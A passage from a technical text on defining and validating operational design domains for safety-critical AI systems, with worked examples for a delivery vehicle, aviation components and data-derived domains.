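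Another way to write the operational design domain is to start from the hazards. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses this approach for a car that parks itself. The paper takes one hazard, failing to detect an object adequately, and traces the chain of events from the presence of the object to a collision, identifying the conditions that affect each event. Detection depends on weather, light, the angle of the sun, speed and the curvature of the road. Braking depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered in sand or gravel.

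The wet road is included because of the braking event. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then set measurable limits in a table that covers lighting, rain, fog, snow and speed but has no entry for the road surface. This may be because their aim is a confidence score for the object detector, but a developer who copied the table would miss the wet slope.

### Taxonomies and formats

People writing an operational design domain can take its attributes from a published taxonomy. The British standards body, BSI, published one in 2020 as PAS 1883. Its content was used in developing an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503 and still in its first edition. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now only a guide to implementing the ISO standard. It removes the superseded material and adds some attributes, including ones for vehicle types and vulnerable road users. Readers who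 want the taxonomy itself will therefore need ISO 34503.

ISO sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery elements, which stay in one place, are zones, road types, slopes, lanes, signs, edges, surfaces and junctions. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location is fixed. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. ISO notes that weather can affect every function from perception to vehicle control, partly because it changes the road surface. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself.

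The position of a camera on its bracket doesn't fit well into any of the three. ISO covers the inside of the vehicle separately, in an informative annex, under the name "operational design conditions". This division would be unhelpful for the delivery vehicle, because a lowered bracket and a rise in the road produce the same error in the estimated distance. The specimen below therefore lists both together.

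ASAM OpenODD provides a way to write attributes from ISO 34503, or any other taxonomy, so that software can process them. ASAM (2025), an association that standardises tools for vehicle development, released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. OpenODD is a data model with instructions for expressing it in YAML (a plain-text format that people can also read), spreadsheets or a language for test scenarios, and for translating between these formats. Once an ODD is written this way, software can check whether a recorded situation or a planned test lies inside it.

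### Setting measurable limits

A limit needs a number and a unit, because "light rain" means different things to a dispatcher in Bergen and one in Madrid. ISO's example defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the same threshold and define heavy rain as starting at 7.7 mm per hour. They also divide fog into five grades by visibility, the worst of which is below 60 m.

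Two of ISO's rules can make an ODD wider than its author intended. If the author includes a general attribute, every attribute beneath it is also included, so an ODD that includes "rain" without qualification includes cloudbursts. If the author includes a zone, everything inside it is part of the ODD unless explicitly excluded. An operator who only draws a boundary around the second city has therefore declared the vehicle fit for every hill and every kind of weather there.

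A limit can also include time. ISO suggests an ODD that tolerates up to two minutes of heavy rain. This would answer the earlier objection that an ODD allowing brief lapses should state how long they may last, but two minutes may not be safe, because the vehicle on the wet slope could hit someone within a few seconds.

### Relations between attributes

An ODD can limit an attribute with a range, or with a relation that makes the limit depend on the value of another attribute. ISO gives the example of a system that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. An ODD written only with ranges would permit speeds up to 70 km/h and permit rain, so it would include travelling at 70 km/h in rain.

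Relations between two attributes may not be enough either. In the constructed example, the vehicle starts braking after 1 second and has 45 m to stop. On a wet level road at 13 m/s, it needs 13 + 13² / (2 × 3), or 41.2 m. On a dry road that falls by 5%, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs 39.9 m at 15 m/s. Both distances are within the limit. At 13 m/s on a wet road that falls by 5%, however, it needs 46.7 m. An ODD that permitted speeds up to 13 m/s on wet roads and gradients up to 5% would therefore still permit the collision.

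Engineers can look for such relations in simulation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted decision trees, which split cases by one threshold after another, to simulated runs. One of their rules puts the car outside the ODD above 43.79 km/h in certain lighting and visibility. Another rule, for the same lighting and visibility, puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough. The two rules therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in light enough rain. In heavier rain, the rules permit fast driving when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbid it when visibility is better, assuming "fog" is in the unit given in their table of limits. An engineer would expect the reverse, so a person should review learned limits before anybody adopts them.

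Once an author has written the relations down, a program can check a situation against them. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD from YAML into logic for a solver, a program that decides whether a set of statements can all be true together. In its example, a parking assistant supports curved parking lots longer than 12 m, but does not support a puddle or snow combined with a position on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Given a curved lot of 13 m with snow on the shoulder, the solver finds that the supported conditions hold but the full ODD does not, because the ODD allows snow or a position on the shoulder but not both together.

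This encoding can accept a situation outside the ODD when a value is missing. Each reported value becomes a statement, but an attribute with no reported value stays free, so the solver returns "satisfiable" if any value for it would put the situation inside the ODD. If the surface sensor were dead, the snowy shoulder would pass because the surface could have been dry. The system should therefore also check whether any possible value would put the situation outside the ODD, and treat a "yes" as an ODD exit. Rafie and colleagues support their tool with 145 unit tests of the translation and with timings on up to 5,000 situations, in which run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Those tests show that the translation is faithful and quick, but can't establish whether the ODD itself is right.

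### A condition nobody listed

ASAM's concept paper, which preceded the 2025 standard, calls an ODD restrictive if anything it doesn't mention is outside it, and permissive if anything it doesn't mention is inside. A blank ODD therefore permits nothing if it is restrictive and everything in the taxonomy if it is permissive. The names are easy to mix up, because a list of things a vehicle "may" do sounds permissive. The paper recommends restrictive as the overall setting but describes permissive as useful for very wide ODDs. Individual statements can still include or exclude things under either setting.

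The argument for a restrictive definition comes from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), which the concept paper quotes. The real world contains conditions that the taxonomy lacks. A restrictive definition clearly places these conditions outside the operational design domain, which is correct because nobody can design a system specifically for conditions that nobody foresaw. Under a permissive definition, it is unclear whether the vehicle is allowed to operate in them.

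This is right about the declaration, but it helps less when the vehicle meets a condition that the taxonomy doesn't contain. Suppose that the delivery vehicle's taxonomy has four road surfaces: dry, wet, snow and gravel. If the author forgot to mention gravel in the ODD, software that applies a restrictive ODD will stop the vehicle on gravel, and software that applies a permissive one will let it drive on. But suppose the vehicle meets a steep street covered in wet leaves. The software has no variable for leaves, so it checks the other attributes and lets the vehicle continue under either setting. With the restrictive ODD, the operator can still say afterwards that nobody had claimed the vehicle was safe there.

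A better defence is to choose attributes close to what the safety argument depends on. The braking rule depends on grip, whatever has reduced it. If the author limits friction as well as rain, the domain also excludes roads made too slippery by leaves, spilt diesel or ice, even if the author never thought of them. However, friction is much harder to measure than rain.

### A specimen for the delivery vehicle

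The operator's earlier ODD was a single line, "paved streets in both cities, in daylight and in dry or rainy weather". The replacement below covers only the second city. Like the vehicle, it is invented, and anyone writing a real ODD would need to support every number with a test.

| Attribute | Limit | How someone or something observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Streets | Paved streets on the approved map, with speed signs in mph | Satellite position compared with the map |
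| Slope | Up to 5%, with the height of the road ahead known to within 5 cm | Surveyed map, renewed after roadworks |
| Road friction | Enough for a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² on the level | Any wet road counts as 3 m/s²; wheel slip gives an estimate at each stop |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Air temperature | 4 to 35 °C | Thermometer |
| Light | At least 1,000 lux, with the sun more than 20° from the camera's axis | Light sensor; clock, position and heading |
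| People and traffic | Ordinary street traffic; no closures, markets or parades | Dispatcher checks the city's list of events each morning |
| Radio link | Stop command arrives within 0.5 s | Test message every second |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Camera mounting | 1.50 m above the road, give or take 3 cm | Measured after every refit and once a week |

The relations need separate statements. In the style of Rafie and colleagues' examples (OpenODD 1.0.0 may differ in its details), they could read:

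```
wet_too_fast:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_wet: true
    speed: > 13 m/s
wet_downhill_too_fast:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_wet: true
    downhill_gradient: > 1 %
    speed: > 12 m/s
delivery_vehicle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - limits_in_the_table
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - wet_too_fast
    - wet_downhill_too_fast
```

The ODD is restrictive, so anything else is outside it. An attribute without a current reading counts as having its worst value.

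The speed limits depend on the tolerances for the camera and the map. If the camera sits at 1.47 m and the road ahead is 5 cm higher than the map shows, a computed distance of 45 m is really 45 × (1.47 − 0.05) / 1.5, or 42.6 m. The vehicle must stop within that distance. It needs 41.2 m at 13 m/s on a wet level road and 40.7 m at 12 m/s on a wet slope of 5%, so it can stop in time in both cases with less than 2 m to spare. A looser tolerance on the camera bracket would require lower speed limits.

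The lower temperature limit keeps the vehicle away from ice, and the upper one prevents the heat-related computer slowdown that delayed braking in the worksheet. An ODD should record the reasons for each limit. Otherwise, a later author may relax a limit after fixing only one of the problems it guards against.

Authors most often leave the right-hand column of the table for later, but writing it early can change the limits. According to the German rail specification, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues quote, an ODD helps developers work out which sensors they need to detect when a system has left it. Friction is the weak entry because the vehicle can detect wheel slip only when it brakes, which may be too late. ISO requires authors to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it remains within them, but leaves monitoring requirements out of scope. How a run-time monitor would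 use these readings is a separate design problem. Some attributes don't need a monitor, such as the position of a camera bracket, which rarely moves unless someone has worked on it.

### Comparing the ODD with the place

ISO calls the conditions where a system will operate the target operational domain. ISO first says that this domain often contains the ODD, then expects the ODD to contain the target domain, so it is unclear which is normally larger. But its instruction to compare the two before deployment is useful. If the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, the operator needs a way to keep the vehicle out of them or a safe fallback.

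ASAM's concept paper compares the conditions expected in a city with a vehicle's ODD. The expected conditions in the city are dense traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, cyclists, fog, rain and snow, but no lorries. The vehicle's ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h, medium traffic, sun and rain, and excludes cyclists. Dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow are gaps, so the vehicle isn't allowed to drive itself there. The difference in speed isn't a gap by itself, because the vehicle can cope with other traffic at 60 km/h without being able to go that fast. A program that only compared the two ranges would still report a gap, because "speed" means the traffic's speed in the city's list and the vehicle's own speed in the ODD.

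The delivery vehicle's operator might find that 8 of the 40 streets on its round are steeper than 5% and that rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour on 35 of 250 working days. It would then have to either serve fewer streets and lose those days, or pay for more brake tests. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen told an ASAM seminar that the industry isn't always clear about the difference between an ODD and a service area (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, 2026). Here the 40 streets are the service area, and the vehicle can be inside it but outside its ODD when rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour.

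### How complete an ODD can be

If an author gives each of the ten attributes in the specimen four levels, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and trying them all at one test a minute would take nearly two years. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Testing pairs is a reasonable way to save time, but it can miss failures like the collision on the wet downhill street, which needed three values together. There are 7,680 triples of values, and thirty tests can cover at most 3,600 of them.

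This arithmetic depends on the author having found the right ten attributes. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list what developers of automated vehicles should consider, and warn that restricting a vehicle to a mapped area does not make validation tractable. Their list of objects includes street dining, funeral processions, draft animals, endangered species, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft, and they end it by asking readers what is missing. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* summarises what they want an ODD to describe, including social norms as well as traffic laws, differences between countries, the freshness of map data, and how often rare events such as police traffic stops occur. The specimen above still omits pedestrians who step out and expect traffic to stop, which a description of social norms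 would cover.

Koopman and Fratrik concede that no list of ODD issues is likely to be complete. They offer theirs as the start of a public master list, so that developers at least don't miss issues that somebody already knows about. According to ASAM's concept paper, a taxonomy can never be exhaustive, but an ODD can be complete relative to its taxonomy if every attribute in the taxonomy is classified as inside or outside the ODD. Software can check this relative completeness, but to find what the taxonomy omits, an ODD's author depends on other people's lists and on visits to the place where the system will operate.

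In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a SAFECOMP 2024 position paper, Ryan and McDermid (2024) think that listing more conditions does not address the main problem. People describe the world in terms of roads and weather, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the boundary of what it handles well need not follow any human category. They show a piece of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. A model may work well in fog that makes driving hard for a person, yet fail on a scene that looks easy. They expect that relying on a human-written ODD will lead to false confidence, and that tightening it will at best "plug a few more holes".

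They would still use a human-written domain to design the model. They would then examine the trained model to find out where it actually works, and look for protections elsewhere in the system before training it further. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. Retraining could also move the boundary of where the model works, and the safety analysis would then need updating.

Ryan and McDermid's criticism of the ODD as a description of the model is persuasive, but establishing the model's own domain is a separate task from the one here. Their criticism is weaker when applied to the ODD as a description of the system. Examining the detector would have revealed nothing about the wet slope, and they accept that declared ranges suit physical components, which engineers design to work within those ranges.

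Even an incomplete ODD limits what anyone may claim. If the operator's ODD excludes night, nobody can cite the safety case to support a night round, even if the author forgot many other conditions. False confidence comes from reading "inside the ODD" as "safe", and a longer list of limits probably encourages that reading. A reviewer should ask what evidence supports each limit before giving any weight to how many there are.

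### ODDs for general AI systems

Road and weather conditions are of little use in defining an ODD for a language model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), from the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes an ODD for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a system's general properties without stating where it will be used, and that a general-purpose model then has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

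Five categories replace scenery, weather and traffic:

- the application, such as law, health or finance;
- users and agents, who include the people in the data and the people who label it, as well as any "human in the loop", whose role the author has to specify;
- the vector, meaning the parts and interfaces through which harm can arise or spread, from sensors and training data to the user interface;
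- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language;
- assets, such as data, computing equipment and money.

Analysts go through every category, including those that don't look risky, and rate the hazards they find by probability and severity. This suits the study of correct outputs because Khlaaf insists that safety analysis must cover harm a system can do while meeting its specification.

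The taxonomy is unfinished as an operating envelope, though. Protected characteristics and assets mostly describe who or what could be harmed, and the categories have no units, limits or relations. It is closer to a checklist for finding hazards, which is how Khlaaf uses it. A developer would have to add conditions that can be true or false at a given moment.

In a constructed example, a language model summarises hospital letters for software that checks drug doses. Its ODD could require typed letters in English, of at most four pages, about patients aged 18 or over, with a doctor reading each summary. Suppose a children's ward starts to use it. The model correctly reports the drug and dose from a letter about a six-year-old, but the patient's age is outside the ODD. The software compares the dose with the adult maximum and raises no alarm.

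### Where the law requires a declared ODD

None of the standards above creates a legal duty by itself. ISO standards are voluntary, and the original PAS 1883 carried a notice that it was not to be regarded as a British Standard. For road vehicles, the duty comes from vehicle approval rules. The European Union adopted an act on automated driving systems in August 2022, and the ODD is an important part of it, according to the European information site Connected Automated Driving (2023). A manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle under the act must describe the vehicle's ODD to the authority.

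The narrower UN regulation on automated lane keeping has its own definition of an ODD. *ODD description elements* (2022), a document from DGITM in the French transport ministry, quotes it beside SAE International's. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has been drafting a broader regulation on automated driving systems and planned to vote on it in 2026. Before relying on the broader regulation, a manufacturer should check whether it has entered into force and whether the country in question applies it, because each country decides separately which UN vehicle regulations to apply.

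Outside road transport, ODD requirements come mostly from guidance, such as EASA's concept paper on machine learning, and technical specifications, such as the German one for rail. However, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses of AI to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings legal duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight.

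## Establishing which inputs the model was validated on

The specimen ODD allows the delivery vehicle to drive in light of at least 1,000 lux. A light sensor can check that limit, but the pedestrian detector receives an array of pixel values, and the same 1,000 lux can produce very different arrays on a shaded street and a wet one reflecting a bright sky. The ODD also leaves out properties that affect detection. In the vehicle's camera image, a person 1.7 m tall standing 45 m away is 1,000 × 1.7 / 45, or 38, pixels tall. At 10 m, she is 170 pixels tall. The braking rule relies on detection at 45 m, but the ODD has no entry for height in pixels, and most people in a purchased collection of street photographs could easily be close to the camera.

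A system ODD can therefore be measurable, and complete relative to its taxonomy, even if nobody knows whether the developer tested the model on the inputs it will receive within that ODD.

### Tracing the ODD to the data

To find out, the developer can trace each attribute of the ODD to the training and test data:

1. Decide whether the attribute can change the model's input. The delay on the radio link can't. Road friction can't either, though the rain that lowers it can.
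2. Write down what the attribute changes in the picture, and which field of the picture's record holds its value. If the collection has no light readings, someone has to estimate them from the exposure settings or mark the attribute as untraced.
3. Work backwards as well. List the image properties that affect detection, such as height in pixels, umbrellas or dirt on the lens, and check whether anything in the ODD limits them.
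4. Count the training pictures and, separately, the test pictures at each level of the attribute and in the combinations that matter to the safety case.
5. Record the test result for each combination next to the number of pictures behind it.

Kaakai and colleagues sort a domain's parameters into environmental, operational and system-health categories, which are a useful prompt for step 3. System-health parameters specify whether the function must still work when parts are worn or have failed. A developer who works only from a photograph collection will probably miss these parameters, because photographers throw away pictures taken through a dirty lens.

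The table shows the results of steps 4 and 5 for a constructed test set of 4,000 pictures of pedestrians. "Dim" means 1,000 to 5,000 lux, which is within the vehicle's ODD. The last column gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, if the pictures are independent.

| Light and distance (constructed example) | Test pictures with a pedestrian | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
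|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, within 20 m | 3,200 | 32 | 1.3% |
| Bright, 20 to 45 m | 760 | 38 | 6.5% |
| Dim, within 20 m | 36 | 0 | 8% |
| Dim, 20 to 45 m | 4 | 0 | 53% |

Only four pictures show a distant pedestrian in dim light, which is too few to establish the miss rate for such pedestrians. The detector missed nobody in dim light, so a report that listed one miss rate per attribute would give dim light the best score, but a detector that misses half of these pedestrians could still find all four. Bringing the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate down to 5% would take 59 pictures without a miss. Fifty-nine successive frames from one video would not be enough, because they are not independent. The developer can collect more pictures, or the operator can raise the minimum light level in the ODD from 1,000 to 5,000 lux, which would rule out using the system on some winter afternoons.

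### Data categories for aviation

Kaakai and colleagues also classify data by how they relate to a given domain. The examples below use the domain of their take-off model, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | The model must generalise to new data of this kind; the system may watch for drift and for regions of weak performance |
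| Edge case | One parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at sea level | The model must respond correctly; developers may add artificial training data; the system may monitor for extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at valid extremes at once | Mach 0.4 at sea level | As for an edge case |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of extremes outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | As for an outlier |
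| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | The model must not receive it; the system sends it to another function; developers ask whether the domain is too small |
| Inlier | Wrong data that look nominal after a processing error | The same point with 20,000 ft scaled to 2,000 ft | Developers keep it out of training; the system cross-checks against a dissimilar input |
| Novelty | Data inside the stated ranges that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air | Developers keep it out of training and look for the missing parameter; the system may catch an output that is out of range |

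Kaakai and colleagues first define a corner case as having at least one parameter at an extreme. That definition would make every edge case a corner case too, although they call the two categories disjoint. They later describe an infeasible corner case as having two or more parameters at an extreme, and the table follows this later wording.

Because the component's domain also extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, the same point can fall into one category for the model and another for the component. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. The component must therefore accept this input but keep it from reaching the model, so its pre-processing has to divert the input to something else, such as a conventional calculation. Likewise, the subsystem that contains the component must handle any input the component is not allowed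 to receive. In practice, when a developer narrows a model's domain, another part of the system must handle the excluded inputs.

Novelties are closest to the hazard on the wet slope, because nothing about the input looks wrong. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number in warm air. If the developers collected their data in cooler air and left temperature out of the domain, the model responds as it would to a nominal Mach number of 0.225. (The figures are only illustrative. A fall from 0.3 to 0.225 at constant airspeed would need air at about 190 °C at that altitude.)

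Developers can search for parameters missing from the ODD by comparing the model's errors with every signal the system records, including signals that neither the model nor the ODD uses. Kaakai and colleagues warn that run-time monitoring may not detect novelties, reasoning that if it could, the developers would already have included the relevant feature in the domain. That seems too pessimistic, because an aircraft normally has a thermometer whether or not anyone has connected its reading to the model's domain.

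The scheme is more a shared vocabulary than a tested method. Kaakai and colleagues present their lists of effects and protections as examples, and they expect validation to depend largely on agreement in a standards committee and, eventually, on regulators. Practitioners were applying the scheme to airborne collision avoidance, flight termination and the spacing of landing aircraft.

### Inside the ranges but outside the distribution

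Pai asks developers to characterise two input distributions as well as the input ranges. The marginal distribution p(x) describes how often each input x occurs overall, and reflects the intended operating environment. The conditional distribution p(x | y) describes how often each input occurs when the required response is y, and reflects the intended function. For the aircraft that detects "no entry" signs, p(x | sign) covers the images its camera takes when a sign is present. Pai calls an input "in-ODD" or "in-domain" if it fits the defined input space, and "in-distribution" if it fits the functional intent. He wants the pre-processing, or the wider architecture, to ensure that the component receives only inputs that are both in-domain and in-distribution.

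The two distributions can give opposite impressions of a test set. Suppose the constructed test set for the delivery vehicle has 10,000 pictures, 2,500 of them in dim light. The marginal share of dim light is 25%, which seems ample. But only 40 of the 4,000 pictures with a pedestrian are dim, so the conditional share is 1%. The dim pictures might come from a camera car that drove along main roads in winter. The other 2,460 dim pictures contain no pedestrians, so they are good evidence about false alarms but can't show how often the model misses a pedestrian.

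A larger test set does not correct such a mismatch. Pai calculates how many independent samples a developer needs for the measured error to lie within ε of the true error, except with probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. The formula works for any distribution, but the guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A developer who collected all 26,393 images at airports without snow would meet the requirement but would not know the miss rate on a snowy taxiway, even if the ODD included snow.

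### The helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a component that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. The model instead uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps half a second apart. The ODD consists mostly of a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, but rules can also exclude combinations of values. The component marks its output as invalid outside the ODD.

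Valot and colleagues allow the bounds to be narrower than the ranges of the system's inputs if the data cover part of a range too thinly or the model behaves poorly there. They give no figures for any bound they narrowed. An ODD should record which reason applies to each bound, because more test data may be enough to reopen a thinly covered region, but a region of poor performance needs a better model first.

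The model's average error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight (190 kg for a ten-tonne helicopter), below the permitted 3%. Valot and colleagues calculate that just over 1,811 samples are enough to place the true average error within 5% of the measured one with 99% confidence.

That calculation applies to take-offs like those in the test set, but the ODD is much larger. It sets a range for each of 14 parameters, so it has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, corners where every parameter is at one end of its range. That is nearly eight times the number of test samples, even if every parameter stayed constant over the 25 time steps. Many of those corners are probably impossible in flight, but others may occur on rare take-offs, such as one that combines an unusually high altitude with an unusually low engine power. The average error is weak evidence of how accurate the model is on those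 rare take-offs.

Valot and colleagues verify one property over the entire ODD, the absence of arithmetic overflow. They propagate the input ranges through the network and show that no intermediate value exceeds the range of its number format. This doesn't establish that the estimated weight is right. Their system design also includes a separate model to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but they leave that model for future work.

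### Deriving a domain from recorded conditions

A domain that followed the data more closely would leave out the empty corners. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer a way to compute one. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the operating conditions, and the method works as follows:

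1. Separate the records that belong to the domain from any that are known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside for step 6.
2. Merge inside records that are indistinguishable at the resolution of the recording equipment. The points that remain are the anchor points.
3. Give each anchor point xᵢ a local affinity, a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter it is αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the width. A formula sets the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors, and isolated anchors get narrower ones.
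4. Combine the local affinities into α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). The result always lies between 0 and 1, and several weak contributions can add up to a strong one.
5. Calculate α at every known outside point. If any value exceeds a chosen limit, take the point with the highest value, shrink the anchor function that contributes most to it, and repeat until all the values comply.
6. Choose a threshold ζ. A condition is inside the domain if α(x) ≥ ζ. To set ζ, decide what share of valid conditions the domain may wrongly exclude, and read the threshold off the records from step 1. With 99 such records and a budget of 10%, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity among them.

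In a constructed example, the delivery vehicle's developer has pictures taken with the sun at 10° and 20° above the horizon, but none in between. With a width of 3°, each anchor contributes exp(−25/18), or 0.249, at 15°. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.751² = 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so 15° is outside the domain. An ODD with a range of 10° to 20° would have included 15°.

The width in this example was arbitrary, and the answer depends on it. The formula that Christensen and colleagues use would set the width at about 5° for these two anchors. The affinity at 15° would then be 0.85, well inside the domain. Two anchors are far too few for serious use, but the example shows that the modeller chooses how large a gap between observations the method allows.

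Now suppose the developer discovers that a sun 15° above the horizon reflects off the vehicle's bonnet into the lens, and marks 15° as a known outside point with a maximum affinity of 0.01. Both widths start at 3°, and the procedure multiplies σ² by 0.8 at each step. It stops after twelve steps, six for each anchor, with both widths at about 1.5°. The affinity at 12° falls from 0.81 to 0.43, so 12° is now outside the domain too. This error is cautious, but it prevents the operator from using the model in some valid conditions.

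The guarantee attached to the threshold limits only how often the domain excludes a condition that belongs to it, and it holds only if future conditions come from the same source as the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues state that it does not control false inclusion, the error that could hurt somebody. They guard against false inclusion with known outside points, which help only where someone has recorded them, and with a mathematical analysis that bounds how far the domain extends beyond the anchors.

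### How well the derived domains matched known ones

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains whose boundaries they knew. For tests with 1,000 anchors, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of accepted points that belong to the domain, and recall is the share of points in the domain that the method accepts. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors.

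| True domain | Kernel method | Kernel density estimate | Gaussian mixture | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a corner cut off | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| Two separate discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.482 |
| Banana shape | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.332 |
| Five parameters with constraints | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.632 |

The convex hull performs badly wherever the true domain has a gap, because it includes the gap. The Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical method, beats Christensen and colleagues' new method in every row of the results table, and they do not claim that theirs estimates densities better. They argue that it suits certification because it gives the same answer whatever the order of the records and can enforce a limit at points known to lie outside the domain. It brought those points below the limit in all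 72 test configurations, and doing so excluded at most 5% of the valid points it had previously accepted.

Fixing the threshold at a round number can let in many points that lie outside the true domain. In the five-parameter case, a threshold of 0.5 produced a derived domain that included 86% of those points. When Christensen and colleagues calibrated the threshold instead, they excluded 93.6% to 99.8% of outside points across tests that included the five-parameter domain.

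They also applied the method to two experimental systems that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, one vertically and one horizontally. Both have a known ODD, which made it possible to check the result.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for a 10% exclusion budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

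Precision stayed above 0.99 for both systems at every threshold, so the derived domains included very little outside the known ODD. But at the calibrated thresholds they left out about 41% and 54% of the test points that belonged to the known ODD, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of it. These omissions are consistent with the 10% budget, which applies only to conditions like those already recorded.

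In a further test, Christensen and colleagues cut an artificial hole in the vertical system's domain, covering aircraft within 300 feet of each other in height and 8 seconds or less from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points in the hole. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the records in the hole served as known outside points. This is good evidence that the method respects a gap that somebody has identified. (A real collision-avoidance system could hardly exclude the moments before a collision, so the hole is a test of geometry only.)

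Much still depends on how the data are encoded. In the horizontal system, for example, bearings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but the method treats them as ordinary numbers, 358° apart. A developer would have to correct this for each such parameter.

### Expert-written and data-derived domains

An expert can include conditions that nobody has recorded yet, such as the first snow in a new city, and can exclude a condition for reasons unrelated to how often it occurs. Experts are much worse at specifying how conditions depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues think that the ranges of some parameters are obvious but that the connections between them, especially those involving weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand. A domain computed from records includes those connections automatically.

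The computed domain has the opposite weakness. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. The researchers have not tested what happens when some records are mislabeled or when conditions change after development.

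Neither approach can find a parameter that nobody measured. If the delivery vehicle's developer computed a domain from the purchased photographs, it would include both rainy streets and the wet slope, because photographs don't record friction. The domain would be a fair description of what the detector can handle, but it would be useless for deciding how fast the vehicle may drive.

A computed domain may also just reflect whatever data the developer happened to collect. A reviewer normally checks whether the data cover the declared domain, but this check is useless if the developer has drawn the domain around the data. Suppose the drivers who collected the delivery vehicle's data avoided streets near schools at closing time because the traffic was slow. If time and place are among the parameters, the domain excludes those streets at that hour, and the operator at least has a chance to notice.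 If they aren't, the domain includes the school crowds, and the developer reports complete coverage even though the data contain no pictures of them.

For the horizontal collision-avoidance system, the derived domain left out 54% of the valid test points, and Christensen and colleagues could see this only because they had an independent ODD to compare it with. This is a strong argument for writing the expert domain first and finalizing it before anyone computes the derived one. Where the expert domain includes a condition that the derived one doesn't, the developer has to collect data or narrow the expert domain, and should record the choice. Where the derived domain includes something the experts excluded, someone should find out how it got into the records. Christensen and colleagues say the comparison can direct expert review but can't replace it.

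Ryan and McDermid object that a model's real limits need not follow human categories. Their objection applies to both kinds of domain, because the computed one also uses coordinates that people chose and doesn't account for what the model gets right or wrong. A developer could partly address this by marking the conditions of failed tests as points known to be outside the domain. Valot and colleagues similarly allow the domain to be narrowed where the model performs poorly.

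However, using test results to narrow a domain can make the reported error rate misleadingly low. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 50 randomly scattered errors on 1,000 test pictures. The developer excludes a tiny region of the domain around each error and reports a 0% error rate on the remaining 950 pictures. Almost all new pictures will fall outside the excluded regions, so the model will still be wrong on about 5% of them. Measuring performance inside the narrowed domain therefore requires fresh data.

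### Aviation guidance on the domain of a component

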